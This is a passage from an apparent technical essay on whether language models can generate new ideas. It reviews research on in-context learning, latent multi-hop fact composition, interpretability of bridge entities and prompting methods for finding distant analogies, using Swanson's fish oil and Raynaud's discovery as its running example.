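Xie and colleagues trained networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts, each with its own rules for which token tends to follow which. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, so in this experiment a prompt could only select among concepts the networks had already learned.

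Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that this depends on how many tasks the network has seen. In their setup, a task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input x and an output y = w·x plus some random noise, and the network has to predict y for a new x. If only the M training tasks w₁ to w_M were possible, the best estimate of w would be

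ŵ = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α_M w_M, with αᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²).

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so this estimate always lies in the convex hull of the training tasks. This is interpolation in the strict geometric sense, but between tasks instead of images.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like this formula. They did very well on their training tasks and badly on new ones, including those halfway between two training tasks. The blend fails at the midpoint because the exponential turns small differences in error into large differences in weight. With noisy examples, one training task soon gets nearly all the weight by chance, and the estimate jumps to that task instead of settling in the middle.

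Networks trained on more tasks increasingly departed from the formula. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they crossed a threshold beyond which they matched ridge regression, a standard statistical method that treats every possible w as a candidate. They then solved the halfway tasks about as well as that method can. With further training on the same tasks, networks below the threshold moved toward the blending formula, while those above the threshold moved away from it. Raventós and colleagues also tried replacing each known task in the formula with a range of similar ones, but the networks still did better than this smoothed version. So smoothing, which explains how Chen's small diffusion models produced new images, isn't enough to explain this result. The networks had apparently learned a method for solving the whole family of problems. However, the new tasks all belonged to that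 family, since each was a weighted sum of eight inputs.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function families. One network was trained on linear functions, some that used all 20 inputs and others that used only two. It identified the right family from the examples in its prompt with almost no loss of accuracy. For functions that used about four inputs, its predictions fell between those of two networks each trained on only one of the families, which looks like interpolation.

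This result did not generalize to other families of functions. A network trained on straight lines and sine waves could continue either one, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together, with both contributing substantially. A likely reason is that a function of four inputs is still a linear function, whereas the sum of a line and a sine wave is neither a line nor a sine wave. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to train a version that used tokens, as language models do, but it barely learned, so they left open whether the result carries over to language.

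### Tasks outside the training mixture

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) later tested how far networks can generalize beyond the region their training tasks came from, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. They trained networks on linear functions of ten inputs, each corresponding to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and used only the points within a certain angle of one pole. Networks trained with angles up to about 120 degrees did well only inside the training region, while those trained with larger angles did well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. An ideal Bayesian estimator whose prior covered only the training region could not have done this, because its estimates would never leave that region.

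In ten dimensions, the region within 120 degrees of a pole covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface, so training had included most of the possible tasks before the networks generalized to the rest. Still, the opposite pole is 60 degrees from the nearest training task, so the networks were not simply copying a close neighbor.

Other theoretical work also finds that variety in training matters, but more is not always better. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that diverse training can let a model handle tasks that had zero probability in training, and finds the same effect in networks like GPT-2. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues solved a simplified model exactly and found that added diversity can help or hurt, depending on how well the training tasks match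 the test tasks. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a training mixture with more extreme cases makes it easier to select the right task but harder to generalize when data are scarce.

Tong and colleagues note that if a task starts with zero probability, no number of examples can raise it. An ideal Bayesian model that answers directly can therefore only mix tasks it already knows. It can still perform a new task by working through familiar steps and writing each result into the context for the next. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on six-digit addition and then tested it on seven-digit addition. The model performed consistently when it followed a plan made of steps it had practiced, but a plan that required seven-digit additions along the way did worse than answering directly.

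The researchers wrote the plans themselves, and they say they did not study how a model would find one. For Raynaud's syndrome, a good plan would be to ask what is unusual about the patients' blood and then what corrects it, but coming up with that plan is already much of the work Swanson did.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many reported successes at combining familiar steps in new ways may be artifacts of benchmark design. A combination can be missing from the training data and still be easy if, for example, another combination in the data produces the same result.

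### Context-directed extrapolation

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi apply the idea of selection to language models in general. In their account, which they call context-directed extrapolation, a model extrapolates from priors (expectations it formed in training), and the context determines which priors become active. In a base model, examples in the prompt select the priors. After instruction tuning (further training on requests and good responses), a plain request is enough. This is probably the published account closest to interpolation within context, although it is about solving tasks and not specifically about new ideas.

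Two findings have been offered as evidence that models do more than repeat likely text. After reading a single definition of the invented phrase "winking at pringles" (to indulge in frivolity), models could interpret new uses of it. Models can also learn to classify film reviews when the labels for positive and negative are swapped or replaced by "Foo" and "Bar".

The rest of the evidence is meant to show that models depend on familiar material. They copy patterns of random tokens less reliably when the tokens are rare in the training data, and they do worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. In a test that asks which remark in a story was a social blunder, the best models scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82.

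Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, add an argument from linguistics. Construction grammar holds that people learn a language as a stock of constructions, each pairing a form with a meaning. Some are fixed phrases such as "kick the bucket", and others are abstract patterns that speakers fill with new words. A tester can therefore put unfamiliar words into a known pattern and see whether a model still understands the meaning. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial want such tests to account for how common the relevant material is in the training data. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) cites three studies in which models learned constructions and four in which they failed. These mixed results would fit context-directed extrapolation if the successes involved common constructions and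 the failures rare ones, but a tally of studies cannot show whether they did.

The account's main weakness is that it can't be tested without an independent measure of how strong the relevant priors are. The claim that models fail outside their training distribution has a similar problem. Bonial and colleagues say their account would be weakened by a model that still applies its knowledge to new problems after testers have ruled out help from training. But ruling that out requires knowing what was in the training data. One of their two predictions also seems backwards. They predict that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should affect results more than removing the cue that selects the right prior. If the cue selects the prior, removing it should have the larger effect.

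Some of the evidence is also old. The models that did worse than children on social blunders were versions of Flan-T5, tested in 2023. Bonial and colleagues conclude that language models understand material but can't apply it to really new problems, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs of long-open conjectures that models produced in 2026. They exclude agents and models that use tools, so their conclusion may not apply to some of those proofs. Their claim about selection holds up much better than their claim about a ceiling on ability.

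### Patterns that exist only in the prompt

If a prompt mainly activates stored concepts, a model should find it harder to use a structure that it first meets in the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) tested this by assigning unrelated words at random to the squares of a grid or the positions on a line. For the grids, the model read a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighboring squares. For the lines, it read random pairs of neighboring words. The model could not have learned in training that "city" was next to "wing", for example, so it had to learn the layout from the prompt.

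In four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo 2), the activations came to reflect the layout, with neighboring words getting similar vectors. The models usually named a valid neighbor when they had to continue the list immediately. They often failed when the list was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens before the answer, even though their activations reflected the layout just as well.

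A second task required the models to use the map. The researchers followed the list with up to ten examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and then gave a new word to apply it to. The open models did poorly, reaching about 40 per cent at best on the four-by-four grid, where guessing any neighbor seen in the list would have scored 33 per cent for a rule that moves one square. Some models passed 75 per cent when they were given the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The map was also less accurate in the models' activations for the examples than for the original list, as if it had not fully carried over.

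Lepori and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all of which use a chain of thought. Some did fairly well on lines but were far less accurate on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates, and hints about the layout also helped. Removing the chain of thought made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes made the smaller Flash model better. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models do.

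The general finding is still useful, because it separates having a pattern in memory from being able to use it. The activations can encode a relation that the model then fails to apply a few lines later. Fish oil and blood viscosity are easier in one respect, since both are familiar concepts with many stored associations. A harder case would be a new theory that a user explains in the prompt and wants the model to connect with something else. (Joining two ordinary facts from a prompt is a simpler task, and it has its own experiments.)

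### How an unnamed concept could enter

Selection explains new instances of a known pattern well, such as a new biography or the wrong answer 12 to 8 + 3. If a model has learned form and content separately, selection can also explain how it blends things the user names. It is a weaker explanation when the model produces concepts that nobody mentioned.

One possible remedy is to put more material into the prompt. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Goedecke filled the context with snippets of poetry, prose and facts before asking for new ideas, hoping to imitate a person with several things half in mind. The models he used, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, responded much the same with or without the snippets. He suspected that their training as assistants had taught them to ignore irrelevant text, though he acknowledged that his prompts might have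 been at fault.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation. If a poem is equally likely to appear before any request, it multiplies every task's weight by the same amount, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. But Goedecke's test was one person's informal trial. He did not report the number of attempts, a measure of how much the ideas changed or a blind comparison, so he could easily have missed small effects. Controlled experiments that put a distant source in the prompt are better evidence.

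When Goedecke named two ideas and asked models to connect them, the models often produced vague links, such as touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium". He got better results by using only ideas about mechanisms and giving the models a specific problem to solve. His prototype eventually produced a few promising ideas that were new to him.

The formula itself can also bring in a concept the prompt doesn't name, if the sum runs over topics as well as tasks. For example, with invented numbers, the question about Raynaud's syndrome might lead a model trained before 1986 to give the topic of blood viscosity a weight of 0.05. If texts on blood viscosity mention fish oil with probability 0.02, this route gives fish oil a probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Texts on dietary fats might mention fish oil more often, with probability 0.05, but if the question gives that topic a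 weight of only 0.0001, that route contributes 0.000005, which is 200 times less.

So selecting a topic that the prompt calls up directly can bring in a concept that the prompt doesn't call up itself. This matches concepts across the corpus through a bridge entity, here blood viscosity, using the same formula as ordinary in-context learning. Even so, fish oil would appear in only one answer in a thousand, among many other things that affect blood, and something would still have to pick it out.

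The calculation also assumes that the model carries over what it learned about viscosity from texts unrelated to Raynaud's, even though the context in the formula's first factor, p(output | topic, context), still includes Raynaud's. Texts that mention both Raynaud's and viscosity never mention fish oil, so a model that had learned only which words occur together would give fish oil a probability of zero. The experiments on small networks don't settle whether language models carry over what they learned in this way, because the examples in the prompts always came from the task that the network had to perform.

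## Combining facts from separate training documents inside the network

Two-hop questions are the most direct test of whether a network can combine facts it learned from separate documents. Answering "Who is the spouse of the singer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon sang it and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. If a model has to answer immediately, without writing anything first, it must combine the two facts inside the network. This is called latent composition, and Lennon, who links the two facts, is the bridge entity.

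### Why the order of the layers matters

The network has to complete both lookups in a single forward pass. As it processes the end of "the singer of *Imagine*", its early layers find Lennon. Later layers use Lennon and the request for his spouse to look up Yoko Ono, and the last layers turn that result into the next token.

Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, and earlier research suggests that models store each fact mainly in a few neighboring layers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) describe how this can prevent a model from combining two facts. Suppose a model is asked who married the singer of a certain song. Layer 20 stores the fact that the singer is John Lennon, and layer 10 stores the fact that Lennon married Yoko Ono. By the time the model has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layer that links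 him to Ono.

If facts were stored in random layers, the first fact would come before the second in half of all pairs, as the lookup requires. Models may also store some facts more than once. With two copies of each fact, there are six possible orders, and the lookup is impossible only when both copies of the second fact come first, so five pairs in six would work. If bad ordering were the only obstacle, accuracy should be at least 50 per cent. A written chain of thought avoids the problem, because the model writes "Lennon" into the context and the next pass starts again at the first layer.

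### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for these two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model that uses 30 million artificial features in place of the neurons. Many of these features correspond to a nameable concept. The researchers then made an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others on a given prompt. In simplified form, the graph for this prompt runs from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

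A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers also intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and Claude named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with these, Claude answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that were not US states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

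The swap is good evidence that the answer depends on an internal representation of Texas, but it isn't evidence that Claude joined facts from separate documents, since many web pages mention Dallas, Texas and Austin together. The graph contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model seems to have composed the answer and also partly remembered it.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The graphs also don't explain why the network attends to some earlier words and not others.

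Several groups have since re-implemented the method, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got similar results in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons instead of artificial features. Small sets of neurons carried out the step from city to state, and the researchers could change the model's output by changing those neurons' activity. This makes it unlikely that the Texas step was a by-product of the replacement model.

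Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested how common the step is. They wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country, and had a language model label and group the features in the attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The labeling model found the bridge in 97 of the 100 graphs, and a manual check found it in two more. The labeling model could see the question, which may have biased its labels toward the expected state or country, but the interventions are stronger evidence. Suppressing the bridge lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling its strength raised it, even on questions that Gemma had got wrong. Some wrong answers may therefore come from a bridge that is present but too weak.

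### Invented people and their birthplaces

To test whether models can combine facts that never appear together in a training document, researchers need to control the documents, so Balesni and colleagues invented the facts. They generated 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

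The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. To give the models practice at combining facts, the training data for 450 of the triplets included both the single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased every question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts rather than particular sentences. This produced 68,580 training examples in total.

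All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, their accuracy on the held-out questions was at chance. The researchers could also check answer probabilities in the two open models. On average, these models gave the right city no higher a probability than a city picked at random from the other test answers.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two fixes on Llama. The first was to put each pair of facts in the right order across the layers. They trained only the first twelve or so layers on the marriages and only the next twelve on the birthplaces, but accuracy on the two-hop questions stayed at chance. Bad ordering alone should have left at least half the questions answerable, so fixing it was unlikely to be enough.

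The second fix trained the network to find the bridge entity. An extra training signal at layer 10 of 32 pushed the internal state at the end of the phrase describing the spouse toward the spouse's name. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and accuracy again did not improve. This result is less informative than the first because the network still wasn't finding the bridge entity on the test questions, which leaves open whether finding it would have been enough to answer them correctly.

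The models did better when the two facts appeared together. Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts had been in the same training document, and also when both were in the prompt, mixed with facts from ten other triplets. The success with shared documents may not be composition, because if Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn to predict one directly from the other without using Hay.

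The most important result came from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers trained Llama on 17 small sets of facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked about the real things indirectly, for example who created Nadia's favorite language. Llama correctly recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, or very roughly three in ten of those for which it could recall both facts.

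Nadia Hassan-Virtanen doesn't exist, so no document could have linked her to Martin Odersky, the creator of Scala. Her name might help with some questions, since Virtanen is a common Finnish surname and one of the invented facts concerned people's country of birth, but it gives no clue to a programming language. This is strong evidence that a language model can match facts across separate documents inside the network, but also evidence that it does so unreliably.

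### A fact can be stored where the network can't use it

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference, but they suggested a reason for the failures. A model learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to use Hay as an input when it learns where Hay was born. To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and the two representations of Hay may not match.

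*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a similar explanation from small transformers trained from scratch. The training data described an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each. It included all 40,000 facts individually and 273,600 two-hop questions, but 2,000 of the facts never appeared in those questions. The networks eventually learned to use these facts as the first hop of a new question, but never as the second hop, however long training continued.

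The networks had eight layers, and the bridge entity emerged at around the fifth. In the example of Russ and Hay, the explanation is that when a network learns Hay's birthplace as a single fact, Hay is in the input, so the lower layers can look up the city and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In the question about Russ's spouse, Hay does not appear until layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace themselves, which they did not learn to do in training. Measurements supported this account. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly, as one would expect if the upper layers only passed the answer on. The formula did noticeably worse for two-hop questions.

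Another experiment tested whether the networks represented a bridge entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. The researchers took the internal state for an entity from one fact and inserted it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, this usually produced wrong answers. Later it produced correct ones, and the networks' ability to answer new questions rose at about the same time. To match fish oil with Raynaud's, a model would likewise need to represent the viscosity it reaches from Raynaud's the same way as the viscosity it learned about from papers on diet.

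These findings may also explain why one real fact helped. Web text often refers to well-known things indirectly and then adds more information about them, so Llama's training data probably included examples that used facts about Scala as a second hop, but it contained no such examples for Hay's birthplace.

If the only problem is that the facts are stored at the wrong depth, running the question through the same layers twice should help, because the model can look up the bridge on the second pass as if it were a new input. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from near chance to 84 per cent on questions where neither fact had appeared in the practice questions. Accuracy reached 66 per cent on real facts written in ordinary sentences.

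This fix seems to depend on the bridge entity having appeared in two-hop training examples. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested bridge entities that had not, and both a standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of the questions. In the earlier experiment, only one fact in 20 was missing from the practice questions, so practically every entity had served as a bridge. Zhang and Chen then designed a looped network that feeds the bridge entity into the second loop as though it were a word in the input. Two of its three versions were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answers. But when the network was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

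If models match concepts across the corpus, a model should be able to connect fish oil to Raynaud's as long as each has appeared with blood viscosity. These experiments suggest that viscosity must also have linked other concepts in the training texts. It probably has, since many medical papers go from a disease to thick blood to a treatment. Connecting two fields through a concept that rarely links anything should be much harder for a model.

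### Real facts without shortcuts

Real facts have the opposite problem from invented ones, because a model may know the answer without combining anything. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Most models' training data are secret, so they searched about 4.8 billion documents from public corpora. They kept a question only if its first item and its answer appeared together in none of these documents. They also dropped questions that a model could answer with the subject left out, and answers in which it wrote down the middle step.

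They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions, scoring each model only on questions where it knew both facts. The results depended heavily on the type of bridge. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o scored 84.5 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6 per cent. When the bridge was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, they scored 5.7 and 6.7 per cent. The overall scores of about 8 per cent mostly reflect the questions about years, which make up 96 per cent of the set. Only 166 questions had a country as the bridge, and models may still be able to guess the country from a university's name, though the researchers removed the obvious cases.

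Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because training texts often present facts about countries together or in combination. By contrast, few texts identify a year by someone's birth and then name that year's Nobel laureate. This explanation fits the finding that models need practice using a fact as the second hop.

Shortcuts can make models look much better at composition than they are. Models scored about three times as high, on average, on a similar set of questions without these precautions. The researchers also found that, for 85 per cent of an earlier set of two-hop questions about celebrities, the celebrity and the answer appeared together somewhere in a single public corpus.

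All the training data for one model, OLMo 7B, are public, so the researchers could search its exact training text for co-occurrences. For 110 questions, OLMo could recall both facts at some point during training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The first item and the answer had never appeared together in its training text. Thirteen cases are few, but they come from ordinary pretraining, without invented facts or special training.

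### Why newer results range from 9 to 100 per cent

Frontier models improved over the following year. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60 per cent of two-hop questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" without written reasoning, and 34 per cent of three-hop questions. GPT-4 answered about 10 and 4 per cent of the same sets, and no model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. The bridges in these questions are mostly numbers, similar to the years on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed.

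Gemini scored 60 per cent when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and 46 per cent without them. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so it may help by giving the model more chances to retrieve the right fact early enough. There is a small chance that the scores are too high, because Google offers no setting to turn off Gemini's written reasoning, and some of it may have gone undetected.

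*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models combine facts stored in their weights with how well they combine facts given in the prompt. It tested 15 open models, with reasoning switched off, on questions that chain real facts, such as the two-hop question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" When the models had to rely on memory, large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of the two-hop questions and at most 12 per cent of those with four or more hops, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, the same models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of the three-hop ones.

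The memory scores may be somewhat too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose first and last items had a direct link in Wikidata, the database they used, but they didn't search training documents for places where the two items appear together. For example, many web pages on *Jaws* probably mention when Steven Spielberg was born. The scores for facts in the prompt don't have this problem, because the names were invented.

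Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a very different result with facts in the prompt. He trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens and tested them on what may be the simplest possible two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years and lists three more people, each described only as born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. The best models, which were 8-billion-parameter transformers, got about 50 per cent, the score expected from working out the answer a quarter of the time and guessing otherwise. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, most of this advantage over guessing disappeared. When the prompt stated a person's birth year directly and contained no unrelated text,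 every model found it at least 99 per cent of the time.

Training most likely explains the difference. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining, before any instruction tuning, and they were much smaller than the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. They were also trained on much less text. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as his 8-billion-parameter models. Latent composition thus seems to develop late, even when both facts are in the model's context. Allen-Zhu suggests including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, while the model is still acquiring its knowledge.

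Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the large models that were perfect on two-hop chains failed a similar task in the same study. Detkov and colleagues gave them a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The models could name a direct neighbor of a given point almost every time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, a random guess would be right about 14 per cent of the time. The chain questions have one correct route and specify which relation to follow at each step, whereas the network task requires the model to choose among several routes and check that its answer isn't a direct neighbor.

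### Joining facts during training

All of this assumes that a model combines the facts when it answers. In a talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Owain Evans, who worked on the experiment with invented people, raised the possibility that a model might instead combine facts during training and store the conclusion, so that it later has to retrieve only that. A forward pass has too few layers to recall a hundred premises one after another, but a model could build a long chain of inferences gradually as it trains.

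An early experiment by Evans's group fits either mechanism. The researchers trained models on documents about made-up chatbots. Some documents said that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked the models to answer a question about the weather as Latent AI's chatbot would, which meant answering in German. Models failed completely when they had seen each fact in only one form. With 300 rewordings of each fact, they did better than chance, but far worse than when the prompt named Pangolin. The later experiment with invented spouses used 30 rewordings and found no sign that models combined the facts. The smaller number of rewordings may not be the reason, because that experiment also asked for a name rather than a behavior.

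*Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), gives a clearer case of inference across documents. They trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, and the model could then name the city as Paris. One distance isn't enough to identify the city, since many places are equally far from Madrid, but several distances together are enough. The most natural explanation is that the model identified the city during training. Treating the unnamed city as Paris makes every further distance easier to predict, so training strengthens the association.

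The same reasoning suggests why most new ideas would not form this way. Training reinforces an inference only if it helps to predict the text in the corpus. No medical paper before 1986 connected fish oil with Raynaud's, so a model that had made the connection would have predicted those papers no better than one that hadn't. The number of possible combinations is also enormous, since a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Evans noted in the talk that a model might need another signal about which conclusions to derive.

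He also proposed a way to test for stored conclusions. Researchers could train one model on the statements "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", and a second model on only the first two. If the second model had combined the facts during training, its internal representation of the link from A to C should resemble the first model's.

### How close a two-hop question comes to a new idea

A model that can't answer two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps is unlikely to find the link between fish oil and Raynaud's in a single forward pass. Success on these questions doesn't show that a model could find the link, though, because they leave out much of what made Swanson's problem hard.

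The most important difference is that a two-hop question specifies the path to the answer. "The spouse of the singer of *Imagine*" includes both steps, finding the singer and then the spouse. "What might help people with Raynaud's?" doesn't mention blood viscosity or give any reason to start with a property of the blood. Swanson also had to choose among many possible bridges, whereas researchers usually write two-hop questions so that each step has only one answer.

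The random-network task is closer to open discovery, because getting from Raynaud's to fish oil also meant naming a point exactly two steps away. Large open models did poorly at this even with the whole network in the prompt. A model working from its weights would have the meanings of real concepts to guide it, which random labels lack, but it would also have to recall the connections and search a far larger network.

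A model may also have trouble combining facts when its training texts state one of them in only one direction. Evans's group found that a model trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. With invented celebrities, the right name was no more probable than a random one, even in a model with 175 billion parameters. A paper on diet would typically say that fish oil lowers blood viscosity, but someone who starts from Raynaud's needs to get from viscosity to fish oil. This step would be easier for a model if some papers stated the fact the other way round, for example in a list of things that make blood less viscous.

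Finally, the answer to a two-hop question is certain if both facts are true. If Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing. But fish oil may not help people with Raynaud's even if both facts behind the idea are true, because its effect on viscosity could be too small to matter or viscosity could be a symptom and not a cause. Latent composition could supply a model with candidates like fish oil, but scores on two-hop questions don't measure whether the model could tell which ones are promising.

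## Written reasoning as the place where distant concepts meet

Models that scored at chance on the two-hop questions about invented people could usually answer them after writing out the intermediate step. In an open question like Swanson's, the model hasn't been given the intermediate step, so it has to write down guesses and work out what follows from each.

Suppose a model trained before 1986 gets the question about Raynaud's syndrome and writes that patients have unusually viscous blood. Those words are then part of its context, so finding something that makes blood less viscous takes one lookup instead of two. If the model then writes "fish oil", it can work on the idea at length, which it can't do in a single pass. For example, it might consider how much fish oil reduces viscosity, or whether thick blood causes the attacks at all.

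A direct answer gives the model one try at coming up with fish oil, while a long chain of thought has room for hundreds. With the invented numbers used earlier, each try has a one in a thousand chance of producing fish oil, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. In 700 independent tries, the chance that it comes up at least once is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50 per cent. Real tries aren't independent, because the model can read what it has already written. That raises the chance if the model moves on to something new and lowers it if the model keeps returning to its early guesses.

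A written guess also changes what the model recalls next, because it shifts the weights of the topics in the Bayesian formula for in-context learning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a geometry problem gives algebraic number theory a weight of 0.001. If the model writes a sentence that is 500 times more probable in texts on number theory than elsewhere, the weight rises to about a third. One sentence can therefore lead the model to draw on a part of the training corpus to which the prompt gave almost no weight. A bad guess has the same effect and can keep the model working in a field that doesn't help with the problem.

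### Two recipes for choosing what to write

Gwern proposed a loop in which software draws two random passages from a database and prompts a model to find a deep, non-obvious connection between them. The prompt includes guiding questions, such as whether the two concepts pose a similar problem in different fields. A second prompt has a model act as a critic and rate the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that pass go into the database, where the software can later draw them for new pairs.

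A set of 100,000 concepts has about 5 billion pairs (100,000 × 99,999 / 2). If each pair took 1,000 tokens, searching all of them would take about 5 trillion tokens. That is large but not absurd, since it is about a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B.

The critic is the weaker part. Suppose 500 of the 5 billion pairs hide a valuable link, and the critic passes 90 per cent of those and only one in a thousand of the rest. It would pass 450 good ideas along with 5 million bad ones. Gwern is optimistic, reasoning that judging is easier than creating, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. But Gwern also wonders whether the results would need outside review, since a search this wide will find bad ideas that the critic wrongly passes.

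The loop would need only one lucky draw to find Swanson's link, pairing a passage on fish oil and viscosity with one on viscosity and Raynaud's. The model would then have both facts in its prompt, which is closed discovery. The loop thus replaces an open question with billions of closed ones. Gwern estimates that it would cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and doubts that limiting the draw to a user's own interests would save much, because the most distant pairs may be the valuable ones.

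Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, start from the problem instead. Their combinational method replaces direct generation of a solution, p(s | P), with three written stages:

p(a | P) × p(m | a) × p(s | P, m).

Here P is the problem, a is an analogue from an unfamiliar field, m is the abstract mechanism that makes the analogue work, and s is the solution. The product describes a sequence of steps and isn't an exact equation. One test problem is controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge. The analogue might be a group of computers that share one cable, the mechanism might be a rule for taking turns, and the solution might be to apply that rule to cars.

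This search is far smaller than Gwern's because the analogue depends on the problem, but it can only find analogues that the problem suggests. The method tries to reduce this limitation by prompting the model for analogues unlike the solutions it has already explored.

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani compared this combinational method with one that varies existing solutions and one that changes the assumptions of the problem. With GPT-4o, the combinational method did relatively best on the loosely defined task of getting separate social groups to mix. When Qwen3-14B generated scientific hypotheses for 100 tasks, varying existing solutions had the highest win rate, at 32.7 per cent against 25.5 per cent for the next-best method. The first experiment had a small sample of ten answers per task, and neither model is close to the current frontier.

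Their analysis of failures is more useful. With the combinational method, the model often wrote down a good analogy but then left its mechanism out of the final answer. Results improved substantially when the researchers made the model preserve the mechanism. A distant concept can therefore appear in the context without affecting the answer, much like the invented word maps that models could represent but not use.

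### From a square grid to number fields

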